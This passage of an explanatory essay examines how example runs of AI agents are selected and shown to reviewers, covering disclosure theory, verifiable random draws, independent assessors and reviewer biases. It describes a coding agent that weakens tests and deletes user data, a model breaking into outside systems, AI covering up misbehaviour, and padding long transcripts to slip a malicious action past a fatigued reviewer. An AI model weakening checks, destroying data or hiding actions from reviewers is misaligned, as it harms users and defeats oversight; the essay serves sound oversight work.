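Suppose a reviewer receives ten clean runs from a pool of 10,000 and wants to know which of two agents produced them. The better agent misbehaves in 5% of its runs, which is the coding agent's rate if we count both weakened tests and deletions, and the worse agent misbehaves in half of its runs.

If someone drew the ten runs at random, all ten would be clean 60% of the time with the better agent (0.95^10) and 0.1% of the time with the worse one (0.5^10). A clean set is 613 times as likely with the better agent, so a reviewer who began by thinking the two agents equally likely should now be 99.8% sure that the runs came from the better one. If the developer picked the runs freely, they could find ten clean ones from either agent, since even the worse agent had 5,000. The reviewer should then still think the two agents equally likely.

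The reviewer will often be unsure how the developer selected the runs. The table shows how many times as likely a clean set is with the better agent as with the worse one, for different probabilities that the developer chose the runs.

| Chance that the developer chose the runs | Ten clean runs | A hundred clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 613 | more than 10^27 |
| 1% | 55 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 1.05 |
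| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A 1% suspicion that the developer picked the runs removes most of the evidential value of ten clean runs, and makes a hundred clean runs weaker evidence than ten. A hundred runs drawn honestly from the better agent would all be clean only 0.6% of the time, so a perfect record mainly suggests that somebody picked the runs. The table is also calculated as if both developers were equally likely to pick their runs. The developer of the worse agent has more reason to, which weakens the evidence further.

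### What a developer's silence reveals

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which a seller can hide facts about a product but can't falsify them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that such a seller may end up disclosing everything.

For example, suppose five developers have each run an agent 10,000 times and counted 0, 20, 100, 500 and 1,000 deletions. If none of them discloses their count, the reviewer will assume the average, 324, for each of them. The three with the lowest counts then gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining two is 750, so the developer with 500 also discloses, and the reviewer can infer that the last developer counted 1,000.

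The same reasoning applies to selections, provided the reviewer knows that the unselected runs exist. A fully sceptical reviewer who sees ten clean runs from a pool of 10,000 will assume that the other 9,990 are bad, so a developer who expects such a reviewer would do better to make all 10,000 available.

Full disclosure requires that the reviewer can verify what the developer discloses, that disclosure costs nothing, and that the reviewer knows the developer has the information. The reviewer must also treat silence with suspicion, which real readers often fail to do.

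If some developers have never counted their agents' deletions, others with high counts can stay silent, and the reviewer can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose half have no count, and their agents are as varied as the rest. In equilibrium, developers with 500 or 1,000 deletions stay silent, and the reviewer's best estimate for any silent developer is 446. Even those with 500 prefer silence, because disclosing would raise the reviewer's estimate from 446 to 500.

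If the reviewer announced a harsher rule and treated every silent developer as having 1,000 deletions, all developers with a count would disclose it. But the reviewer would greatly overestimate the deletions of most developers without one, and the typical (root mean square) error would rise from 335 deletions to 550. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) proves a general version of this result. In its model, one side holds evidence, can show any part of it and always wants a higher reward, while the other wants the reward to match the truth. If the side with evidence shows all of it whenever hiding some would gain them nothing, the other side can't do better by committing to a rule in advance.

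The theorem assumes the evidence is fixed, though. A developer who knows that missing records will count heavily against it has a reason to start keeping them, and a regulator may accept less accurate judgements now to get better records later.

### When a chosen sample can still inform

A reviewer who can check only a little of the evidence may benefit from letting the developer choose what to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check at most one of two facts before accepting or rejecting a request. Suppose an agent has separate scores for competence and honesty, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. A reviewer who always checks competence, and approves if it is above 1/2, is wrong a quarter of the time. If the developer chooses which score to show, and the reviewer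 approves if it is at least 2/3, the reviewer is wrong only a sixth of the time.

When a developer selects the examples, reviewers need to know how many runs it chose from as well as how the chosen runs scored. Almost any developer with 10,000 runs, each either clean or bad, can find ten clean ones. Those ten show only that the pool contains at least ten clean runs. If the developer chose them from 12 runs, at most 17% of the pool is bad, but if it chose them from 10,000, the share could be as high as 99.9%.

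Glazer and Rubinstein also find that the best rule may be to hear the developer's claim first and then choose at random which fact to check. For the coding agent, the developer could label all 10,000 runs, and the reviewer could then check a random sample of the labels. If the developer had labelled the 480 weakened tests as fixes, 5.5% of the runs with that label would be wrong. A reviewer who checked ten of those runs at random would find at least one error 43% of the time, and one who checked a hundred would do so 99.7% of the time. The reviewer would also have the developer's counts and some evidence about whether to believe them.

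When runs are scored on a scale, a chosen sample can be more informative than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random ones. Suppose each run's score is the agent's quality plus normally distributed noise. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the agent's quality, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single random score. A reviewer who knows the score is the best of ten can subtract the 1.54 standard deviations and get a better estimate than one random score would give. If the reviewer thinks the score was picked at random, they will overrate the agent by that amount on average.

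With other kinds of noise, selection does harm. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values are more common, the best of ten varies 1.24 times as much as a random score, because one lucky run can lie far above the rest. In general, when quality shifts every score equally, selection helps if the logarithm of the ratio of the noise's density to its cumulative probability is concave, and hurts if it is convex. A reviewer could use this result for scores such as the time saved per run, but only if the developer reveals how many runs it chose from.

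### Why a small distance does not vouch for the selector

A small MMD or transport distance between the selection and the pool is useful evidence when the selector has no interest in the outcome and someone chose the distance measure beforehand. It offers much less protection against a selector with a motive. Very different selections can all be close to the pool, so a small distance is a weaker defence for a developer accused of choosing flattering runs.

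With the simple kernel that compares the coding agent's runs only by behaviour, a selection of eight fixes and two honest failures has an MMD of 0.087, about half the figure for ten random runs. By this measure the selection is unusually representative, yet it leaves out every weakened test and every deletion. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that a company whose decisions are unfair can publish a subset of its data that looks fair and that statistical tests can't easily distinguish from the full data. So a small reported distance isn't enough on its own to show that a selector can be trusted.

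The reported distance can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team tries fifty embeddings and keeps the one that gives its ten examples the smallest distance. That embedding may be the one that captures the fewest differences between runs. At the extreme, a kernel that gives every pair of runs a similarity of 1 makes the MMD zero for any selection. Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry about companies' alignment benchmarks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, since it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. The reviewer can reduce this problem by choosing the distance before seeing any results and by testing the selection on a second measure that the team did not use.

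To guard against distortion by the agent, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating everything a potentially adversarial agent writes as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure.

### Protecting the draw

The reviewer doesn't need to trust the selector if the procedure leaves the selector nothing to choose. The developer first has to fix the pool of runs and count them. It can give the reviewer the count and a cryptographic hash of the full list, a short code that changes if anyone alters, adds or removes a record. This prevents the developer from dropping the 500 bad runs once it knows which runs the reviewer will read.

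Drawing runs at random doesn't prevent the developer from leaving some out before the count, which can happen by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found these while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, which a random draw from the original 141,000 could not have included. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. To check for missing runs, a reviewer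 could compare the developer's count with something recorded separately, such as run numbers issued at launch or computing bills.

Once the pool is final, the reviewer supplies the random number that determines the draw. If the developer draws in private, it can keep drawing until it likes the result. With the coding agent, the developer would need 1.7 attempts on average to get ten runs with no weakened test or deletion. With an agent that misbehaves half the time, it would need 1,024, which a computer can do in under a second. The reviewer supplies the number after the pool is final because a developer who knows it in advance can arrange the list to suit it. Kernel thinning needs the same precaution. If neither side trusts the other, they can agree to use the result of a future public lottery.

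Publishing each run's inclusion probability lets anyone correct for uneven sampling and see which runs had no chance of appearing. It also exposes a loophole that is easy to miss. If the developer may withhold a drawn run as confidential and replace it, every run it would withhold has an inclusion probability of zero. It is safer to leave the place empty and count the missing run as possibly bad. With nine clean runs and one withheld, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour is then 39%, compared with 26% for ten clean runs.

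Keeping the raw records lets others check summaries and labels later. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which mattered more because the survey was small. It judged the report's evidence inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low.

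A second selector helps most when its interests oppose the first one's. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that competition between such parties can bring out the truth even when the person deciding isn't sophisticated enough to be suspicious of what a party leaves out. A critic who can search the coding agent's pool needs to find only one deletion to refute a claim that there are none. The critic's picks are no better than the developer's for estimating how often deletions happen, so the random draw is still necessary. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, give a similar role to a supervisory authority, which can demand the full dataset and calculate the fairness measure itself instead of relying on the subset the company gave its auditor.

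### What outside assessors can see and publish

Few outsiders have had the access that a second selector needs, but the terms of access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an assessment for METR under the older arrangement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

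They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this themselves. This is a single case, but it is what a sceptical reader would expect from the theory of disclosure.

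Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, which is one of the conditions under which full disclosure fails. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets some outsiders see more than the public does. Six METR staff work in its offices with its internal tools and access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

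OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

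NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. This affects sampling because an assessor with an employee's access can define the pool of runs and draw from it, whereas under a narrower agreement the scope is already part of the selection, and any run outside it has no chance of being included.

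Redaction is a further round of selection, made after the assessor has seen the evidence. Assessors have begun to negotiate the right to say how much it matters. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) states that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redactions. An earlier joint assessment of four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such statements make redactions easier to interpret, provided that readers trust the assessor.

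They still cannot see the evidence itself. METR also found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in that report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, declined to provide the unredacted version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Public summaries can also be more definite than private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

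*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors choose pieces of a company's AI research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI assistance. If they can't, development that depends on that work stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a sample is enough to detect systematic failures at modest cost. If a fifth of all projects would fail, auditors who drew ten at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. But the proposed auditors look for important work, so the failure rate they observe would not be an estimate for the whole company unless they also drew some projects at random.

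The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers for both random and chosen trajectories. The developer sends the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that the random ones were drawn at random. The Office could check the draw if the developer first submitted the number of runs and a hash of the list of runs, and the Office then replied with a random number for selecting the sample.

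## How reviewers misjudge behaviour from the examples they see

Even when nobody can tamper with the draw, the reviewer still has to interpret the runs. Many of the earlier guarantees hold only if the reviewer applies the weights. People often don't, and psychologists and economists have measured what they do instead.

Reviewers make several different mistakes when they judge behaviour from examples. In a review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, Benjamin treats false beliefs about random processes separately from errors in updating beliefs. A reviewer may trust ten runs too much, forget how they were chosen, or give one memorable run too much weight despite knowing the true rate of a behaviour. Correcting one of these errors may not correct the others.

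### Reading too much into ten runs

In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a "belief in the law of small numbers", the tendency to expect a small sample to resemble its source as closely as a large one would. They found it even among research psychologists. In 1992 Griffin and Tversky showed that people focus on how one-sided the evidence is and give too little weight to how much of it there is. In one task, a spun coin favoured one side by three to two, but participants didn't know which. Three heads in three spins and 18 heads in 33 spins both make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads, but participants were much more confident after the three spins.

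This error matters when a reviewer compares two versions of an agent. Suppose both versions of the coding agent fix the bug in 82% of their runs, and the reviewer reads ten random runs from each. The number of fixes in the two samples will differ 77% of the time, and will differ by at least two 37% of the time. A reviewer who expects ten runs to match the pool will mistake these chance differences for an improvement or a decline.

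Small samples can also make a choice between gambles look easier than it is. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined experiments in which people chose between two options with uncertain payoffs. Some participants read the probabilities, while others learned about the options by drawing outcomes until they felt ready to choose, typically after about 20 draws. In the samples people drew, the average payoffs of the two options differed by a median of about 40%, whereas the expected payoffs in the gambles others read about differed by 19%. The larger difference may be one reason people stopped sampling so soon.

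### Forgetting the runs that nobody shows

Even a large sample of examples can mislead a reader who ignores how it was filtered. Enke (2020) tested this in *What You See Is All There Is*, a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if there were too few.

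In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who guessed "above 100" saw the first four, which average 130. But participants knew the rule, so they could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100. Such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. The 74 people in this group estimated 119.4 on average. A control group of 38 people, who saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, estimated 109.8 on average.

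Enke scores neglect on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully for the missing numbers, to 1, for someone who just averages the visible ones:

neglect = (estimate − correct answer) / (visible average − correct answer).

In this round, the mean estimate gives a score of 0.47. Across all eight rounds, neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the first group than in the control group, depending on the statistical method.

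On average, participants made about half of the necessary correction, but few did so consistently. Of those whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers. A panel of reviewers might divide in the same way, so that its average matches no reviewer's estimate. If half of them estimate a deletion rate of 0.2% and the other half estimate 10%, the average is 5.1%.

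Most people who ignored the missing numbers could have corrected for them. When Enke asked participants for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version, the computer showed four of eight numbers, chosen at random, so there was no filter to correct for. Participants knew that the four unseen numbers had an expected average of 100, but many still reported the average of the visible ones. Enke concludes that people often don't think of the missing numbers at all. Participants in the random version were in a similar position to a reviewer who reads ten random runs and also knows the count for the whole pool.

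A better filter can make this mistake worse. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found that people in an investment game strongly neglected selection when learning from other players' results. The bias was more severe when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors take on fewer bad projects, so their results look better. Similarly, the better a selector is at finding problems, the worse the agent will look to a reader who forgets that the runs were chosen for their problems, as with the inflated failure rate among the *Signals* runs.

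Even telling reviewers that an example is unusual may not help. In a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, summarised in Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, people read a vivid story about someone who abused the welfare system. Their attitudes to welfare became less positive whether the researchers described this person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients. If reviewers respond the same way, labelling a run "unusual" will do little to limit the influence of a deletion in it.

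### One vivid example against a stated rate

News reports often combine a few personal stories with a statistic, much as a selection of examples combines transcripts with weights. Media researchers have tested what readers remember when the stories don't match the statistic.

In *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), people read a report about American family farms, a minority of which were failing. One version described only failing farms, another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a third mixed the two in a different proportion. The reports also gave the number of failures, either precisely or vaguely. Readers who saw examples in true proportion estimated the share of failing farms most accurately. Those who saw only failing farms did worst, although the report contained information that could have corrected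 them. The differences were still there one or two weeks later.

The severity of the examples matters as well as their proportions. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) tested versions of a carjacking story with examples ranging from nearly typical to extreme. Readers who saw examples of fatal carjackings greatly overestimated how often victims die. Readers of the most extreme version also considered carjacking a more serious national problem, and precise figures did not reduce this effect. They rated the report as no less accurate than other readers did, so a reviewer may not notice that a selection of examples is distorted.

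Across the many experiments of this kind, examples seem to affect estimates of frequency more than they affect personal opinions. The effect looks less certain once analysts account for several measurements often coming from the same study.

Unlike newspaper readers, reviewers of agents have a professional reason to attend to the numbers, and some have training in statistics. But a transcript of an agent deleting a user's records is at least as vivid as a paragraph about a farm, and it takes much longer to read than the label above it.

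Suppose the reviewer's ten runs include one deletion labelled "0.2% of runs". If neglect averages 0.5, as in Enke's experiment, the average estimate will again be 5.1%, about 25 times the true rate. This figure is only an illustration, because Enke's participants had to work out the correction, while the reviewer only has to read it off the label.

A reviewer can also state the rate correctly and still decide as if it were higher. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, holds that people who read about a small probability tend to give it too much weight. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 for losses, a stated probability of 0.2% influences the decision as much as 1.3% should. Experiments of this kind usually use more moderate probabilities, so the estimate may be less reliable for something this rare.

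### Rare behaviour in a random sample

People who learn about a rare event by sampling tend to make the opposite mistake. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then chose one button to play for real.

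In one problem, which resembles the decision about the coding agent, participants could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across all six problems, the share choosing the option with the higher expected payoff differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was consistent with rare events having less influence after sampling.

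Much of the difference came from what the samples contained. The typical student drew 15 outcomes in total, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. Chance alone would produce this in small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about 392 will see it fewer than twice, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often. When the rare event was bad, 92% of students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

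The meta-analysis suggests that the original experiment overstated the typical size of this gap. Wulff and colleagues found an average difference of 9.7 percentage points across the studies they combined. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, and nearly zero on this measure when both were risky. If the pattern carries over to agents, the gap should matter more when a reviewer decides whether to deploy or reject an agent than when they choose between two agents that each sometimes fail.

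Missing outcomes again explained a large part of the gap, but not all of it. In 36% of the trials in which people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. Even when Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which the sampled frequencies closely matched the true probabilities, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

It is less clear whether people undervalue rare events they have seen. About half of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed found that people give such events too little weight, and about half found that they give them too much. Klingebiel and Zhu argue that people choose differently from samples than from descriptions partly because a description gives the probability for the whole population, while a sample gives only a frequency. In their experiments, people who chose from samples responded to how strong the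 sample's evidence was that one option was better. Some apparent neglect of rare events may therefore be reasonable caution about a small sample.

A reviewer who reads forty random runs of the coding agent has a 92% chance of seeing no deletion. Almost all the others will see exactly one, which is 2.5% of their sample and more than twelve times the true rate. The rates observed by many such reviewers would average out to the true rate, though no single reviewer would observe it. Those who see no deletions can easily conclude that the agent doesn't make them, although forty clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 7.2%. The problem is more severe here than in the experiments by Hertwig and colleagues because deletions are rarer than any event they used, the rarest of which had a probability of 2.5%.

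So the reviewer with one labelled deletion will probably overreact, and the reviewer with forty random runs will probably not react at all. Which mistake is worse depends on the available decisions. In the section on scenario reduction, we used invented losses, with each deletion counted as 1,000 hours. Under those losses, removing the agent's permission to delete files is the best choice whenever the deletion rate is above 0.05%. A reviewer who believes the rate is 5% will still make that choice, but one who believes it is zero will grant full permissions, raising the average loss from 0.87 to 2.37 hours per run.

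If the reviewer can only grant full permissions or reject the agent, overestimating the rate becomes the harmful mistake. Full permissions are the better choice at the true rate of 0.2%, but rejection is better above 0.26%. A reviewer who overreacts even slightly to the deletion would reject an agent that, by these numbers, they should accept.

### Order, fatigue and disagreement

The order of the runs can also affect the reviewer's conclusion. Wulff and colleagues found that if people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, the later half of the sample predicted their choices better than the earlier half, by 4 to 8 percentage points depending on the measure. When the experimenter set the number of draws, order made no difference.

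One possible explanation is that people stop when they see something striking, so the most influential outcome comes last. Stopping there also distorts estimates of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a reviewer reads random runs of the coding agent until the first weakened test or deletion, then estimates the share of bad runs from those read. The estimate will average 16% when the true share is 5%. Deciding beforehand how many runs to read avoids this distortion and, judging by these experiments, may also reduce the effect of order.

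Long transcripts make fatigue a concern as well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions one at a time. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further action reviewed, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the less tired reviewer caught enough additional dangerous actions to outweigh those that nobody checked.

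These results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to data from real people. If the same curve applied to a reviewer reading ten transcripts of twenty actions each, attention would start to fall in the second transcript and reach its minimum in the fourth. Real reviewers may do much better, because the actions in a transcript form a story and reviewers don't have to approve each one. But a selector who can't rule out fatigue should not always put the severe runs at the end, and could vary the order between reviewers.

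Padding can also mislead reviewers. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, fifty harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. A developer could hide something from a reviewer in the same way, by putting it deep inside a long, dull transcript.

Even alert reviewers may disagree about what they have read. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was 0.52. The model called 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. The share of actions reported as needing attention would therefore be 30% with the pragmatic reviewer and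 64% with the cautious one, without any error in sampling or arithmetic.

A model playing a role is weak evidence about people, but human annotators have not done much better on agents' records. The three people who judged the runs in the *Signals* study had an agreement score of 0.48 on which were informative. Better sampling can't remove this disagreement, but a written definition of each behaviour might reduce it, especially if it includes rules for borderline cases, such as an agent that deletes a file the user hadn't mentioned but could easily restore.

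Summaries written by a language model save reading time, so they may reduce fatigue, but they can also raise reviewers' confidence with little or no gain in accuracy, as in the experiments on SySLLM and on GPT-4's explanations. A cautious reviewer would read at least some of the runs before seeing the summary, so that their first impression doesn't depend on it.

### Changing how the examples appear

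Enke tried several ways to make people remember the missing numbers. The table shows how much each one reduced neglect on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Reduction in neglect |
|---|---|
| A stand-in on the screen for each missing number | 0.4–0.6 |
| A one-line hint to consider the missing numbers | 0.2–0.4 |
| Simpler visible numbers, or fewer of them | 0.2–0.3 |
| Six practice tasks with feedback | none detected |

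All the participants knew the selection rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting, so stating the rule once is not enough. The hint, shown both in the instructions and on the screen where people entered their estimates, lowered the median score from 0.50 to 0.10. The mean fell only from 0.50 to 0.30, which suggests that some people still ignored the missing numbers or didn't know how to correct for them.

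For the coding agent, a label could read: "You are reading 10 of 10,000 runs. Of the 9,990 you are not reading, 19 deleted user data." The counts describe the unseen runs, which the reviewer would have to think of unprompted if the label only read "chosen because the agent deleted user data". The label would work best beside the box where the reviewer enters a judgement.

In the third row of the table, the missing numbers were equally easy to work out in the simple and complicated versions, so the difference came from how much attention the visible numbers required. Ten transcripts require far more attention than four numbers, so reviewers could neglect missing information more than people did in the laboratory. A selector might ask reviewers to judge each run first and estimate frequencies later, on a separate page that contains only the counts.

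The most effective change was to make the missing data visible. An icon array, a grid with one small symbol per run, does something similar for a pool of runs. The coding agent's array would have 10,000 symbols, with the 20 for deletions in a different colour, so the reviewer could see at a glance that deletions like the one they had read about are rare. Doctors use smaller arrays to explain the risks of treatments. Enke's control group gives some reason to expect an icon array to help, although those participants saw six numbers instead of thousands of symbols.

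Counts are also easier to combine than percentages. A reviewer may struggle to work out what a scanner's flag means from a deletion rate of 0.2%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. This is much easier when the reviewer is told that 20 of 10,000 runs deleted data, and that the scanner flagged 14 of those and 1,597 others. However, reading "20 runs" rather than "0.2%" may make a reviewer picture 20 harmed users, so counts could increase overreaction even as they improve understanding.

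Showing examples in their true proportions gave the most accurate estimates in the farm experiment, but a proportional selection of ten would include no deletions. One compromise is to show a proportional group and a severe group on separate pages, each with its own heading. None of the experiments above tested this layout. The welfare study suggests that a heading alone would not stop readers from generalising from the severe group, so each heading should probably also include the counts.

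Reviewers could also learn how often outcomes occur by sampling many of them. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that psychologists may have come to see people as poor statisticians partly because experiments since the 1970s have largely removed learning from their tasks. A reviewer could press a button to see one-word outcomes, such as "fixed" or "deleted data", from a thousand random runs in a few minutes. They would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one deletion, compared with 8% for someone who reads forty transcripts. However, even in studies that used large samples or other methods to reduce sampling error, Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 14.8 percentage points between choices based on sampled outcomes and choices based on descriptions.

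Asking reviewers for an estimate both before and after they see the true rate would at least show how much they correct it. Suppose a reviewer reads the ten runs with one deletion and estimates that the agent deletes data in 8% of its runs, then sees that the true rate is 0.2% and lowers the estimate to 3%. Their neglect score falls from 0.80 to 0.29. Asking for the first estimate might also do harm, because people can become attached to an estimate once they have stated it. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants who saw two other people's estimates after giving their own mostly refused to change their own. It may therefore be better to ask for both estimates when testing a display on volunteers, and to show the actual reviewer the counts from the start.

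These experiments used numbers, gambles and news stories, and most measured estimates or choices within a single session. They are a reasonable guide to which remedies to try first on agent transcripts, but the size of the improvement could be quite different.

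## Assembling a set of examples and testing it

The reviewer of the coding agent can grant it full permissions, deploy it without permission to delete files, or reject it. We combine the methods from earlier sections into one procedure for choosing the ten runs that will inform this decision, and then test whether the choice was good.

### From the decision to the draw

The reviewer starts by writing down the decision and the questions whose answers could change it, such as whether the agent's ordinary fixes are readable, whether it admits failure, and whether and when it weakens tests or deletes data. These questions are usually too vague at first to search for in the logs. Dubois and colleagues advise starting with a broad question, reading some of the logs, and only then deciding which concrete signals to look for. "Is the agent careful with files?" might become "Does it ever delete a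 file it did not create?" The reviewer should finish this early reading before anyone chooses the ten examples, so that nobody can fit the questions to the examples.

The developer then finalises the pool, counts the runs and gives the reviewer a hash of the list. Analysts often remove incomplete runs at this stage, as Dubois and colleagues do in their worked example. That is risky here because an agent may crash after deleting files its own environment needs, and its run will then look incomplete. Keeping incomplete runs in the pool under a separate label is safer.

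Different parts of the selection need different representations, and the random draw needs none. The selector can find typical runs by sorting the pool by the four behaviours and then comparing the fixes by edit distance on full commands. It can find severe runs by using a scanner's estimate of harm, followed by a stricter check.

The ten places could reasonably go to four typical runs, three severe ones and three that the reviewer draws at random. The typical runs could be three fixes and one honest failure. Suppose greedy selection followed by local search picks fixes that stand for 4,900, 2,200 and 1,100 runs, and the honest failure stands for 1,300, so the weights add up to 9,500. The other 500 runs are the weakened tests and deletions, so the severe group could show one weakened test and two deletions, preferably from different repositories. These three runs should have counts instead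 of weights, because they represent only themselves.

The selector should hand over these seven runs before the reviewer supplies the random number for the last three. Otherwise it could choose typical runs that match the random ones, and the random runs would no longer be an independent check.

| Part of the selection | What it supports | What it cannot support | Numbers beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
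| Four typical runs | A judgement of how the agent usually works, such as whether its fixes are readable | Any claim that worse behaviour is absent | The number of runs each one stands for, and their average distance from it |
| Three severe runs | The fact that the agent can do this, and an account of how it happened | An estimate of how often it happens | 480 weakened tests and 20 deletions in 10,000 runs, or the scanner's count and error rates |
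| Three random runs | A rough check that the typical runs and the labels are honest | Any conclusion about rare behaviour | The size of the pool, and the 63% limit explained below |

Three random runs are a weak check. If all three are clean, the agent could still misbehave in up to 63% of its runs, at 95% confidence. If the developer had labelled all 480 weakened tests as fixes, the reviewer would draw one of them only 14% of the time. But if half of all the labels were wrong, the reviewer would find at least one error in the three runs 88% of the time. The reviewer can strengthen the check by agreeing beforehand to draw thirty more random runs if any label is wrong.

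The three groups then go on separate pages. Counts that cover the unseen runs appear next to where the reviewer records a judgement.

### When only catastrophic harm matters

Suppose someone else has already judged the agent's ordinary work, and the reviewer only has to decide whether the agent might destroy data. Readable fixes and honest failures no longer affect that decision, so the set needs only one ordinary run. The most useful one is a harmless clean-up that closely resembles one of the deletions, because comparing the two shows what the agent did differently when it caused damage.

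Six of the examples can be severe runs that differ in repository, command and target. Some of these could be runs where file permissions blocked what the agent attempted, since they show what it might do with more access.

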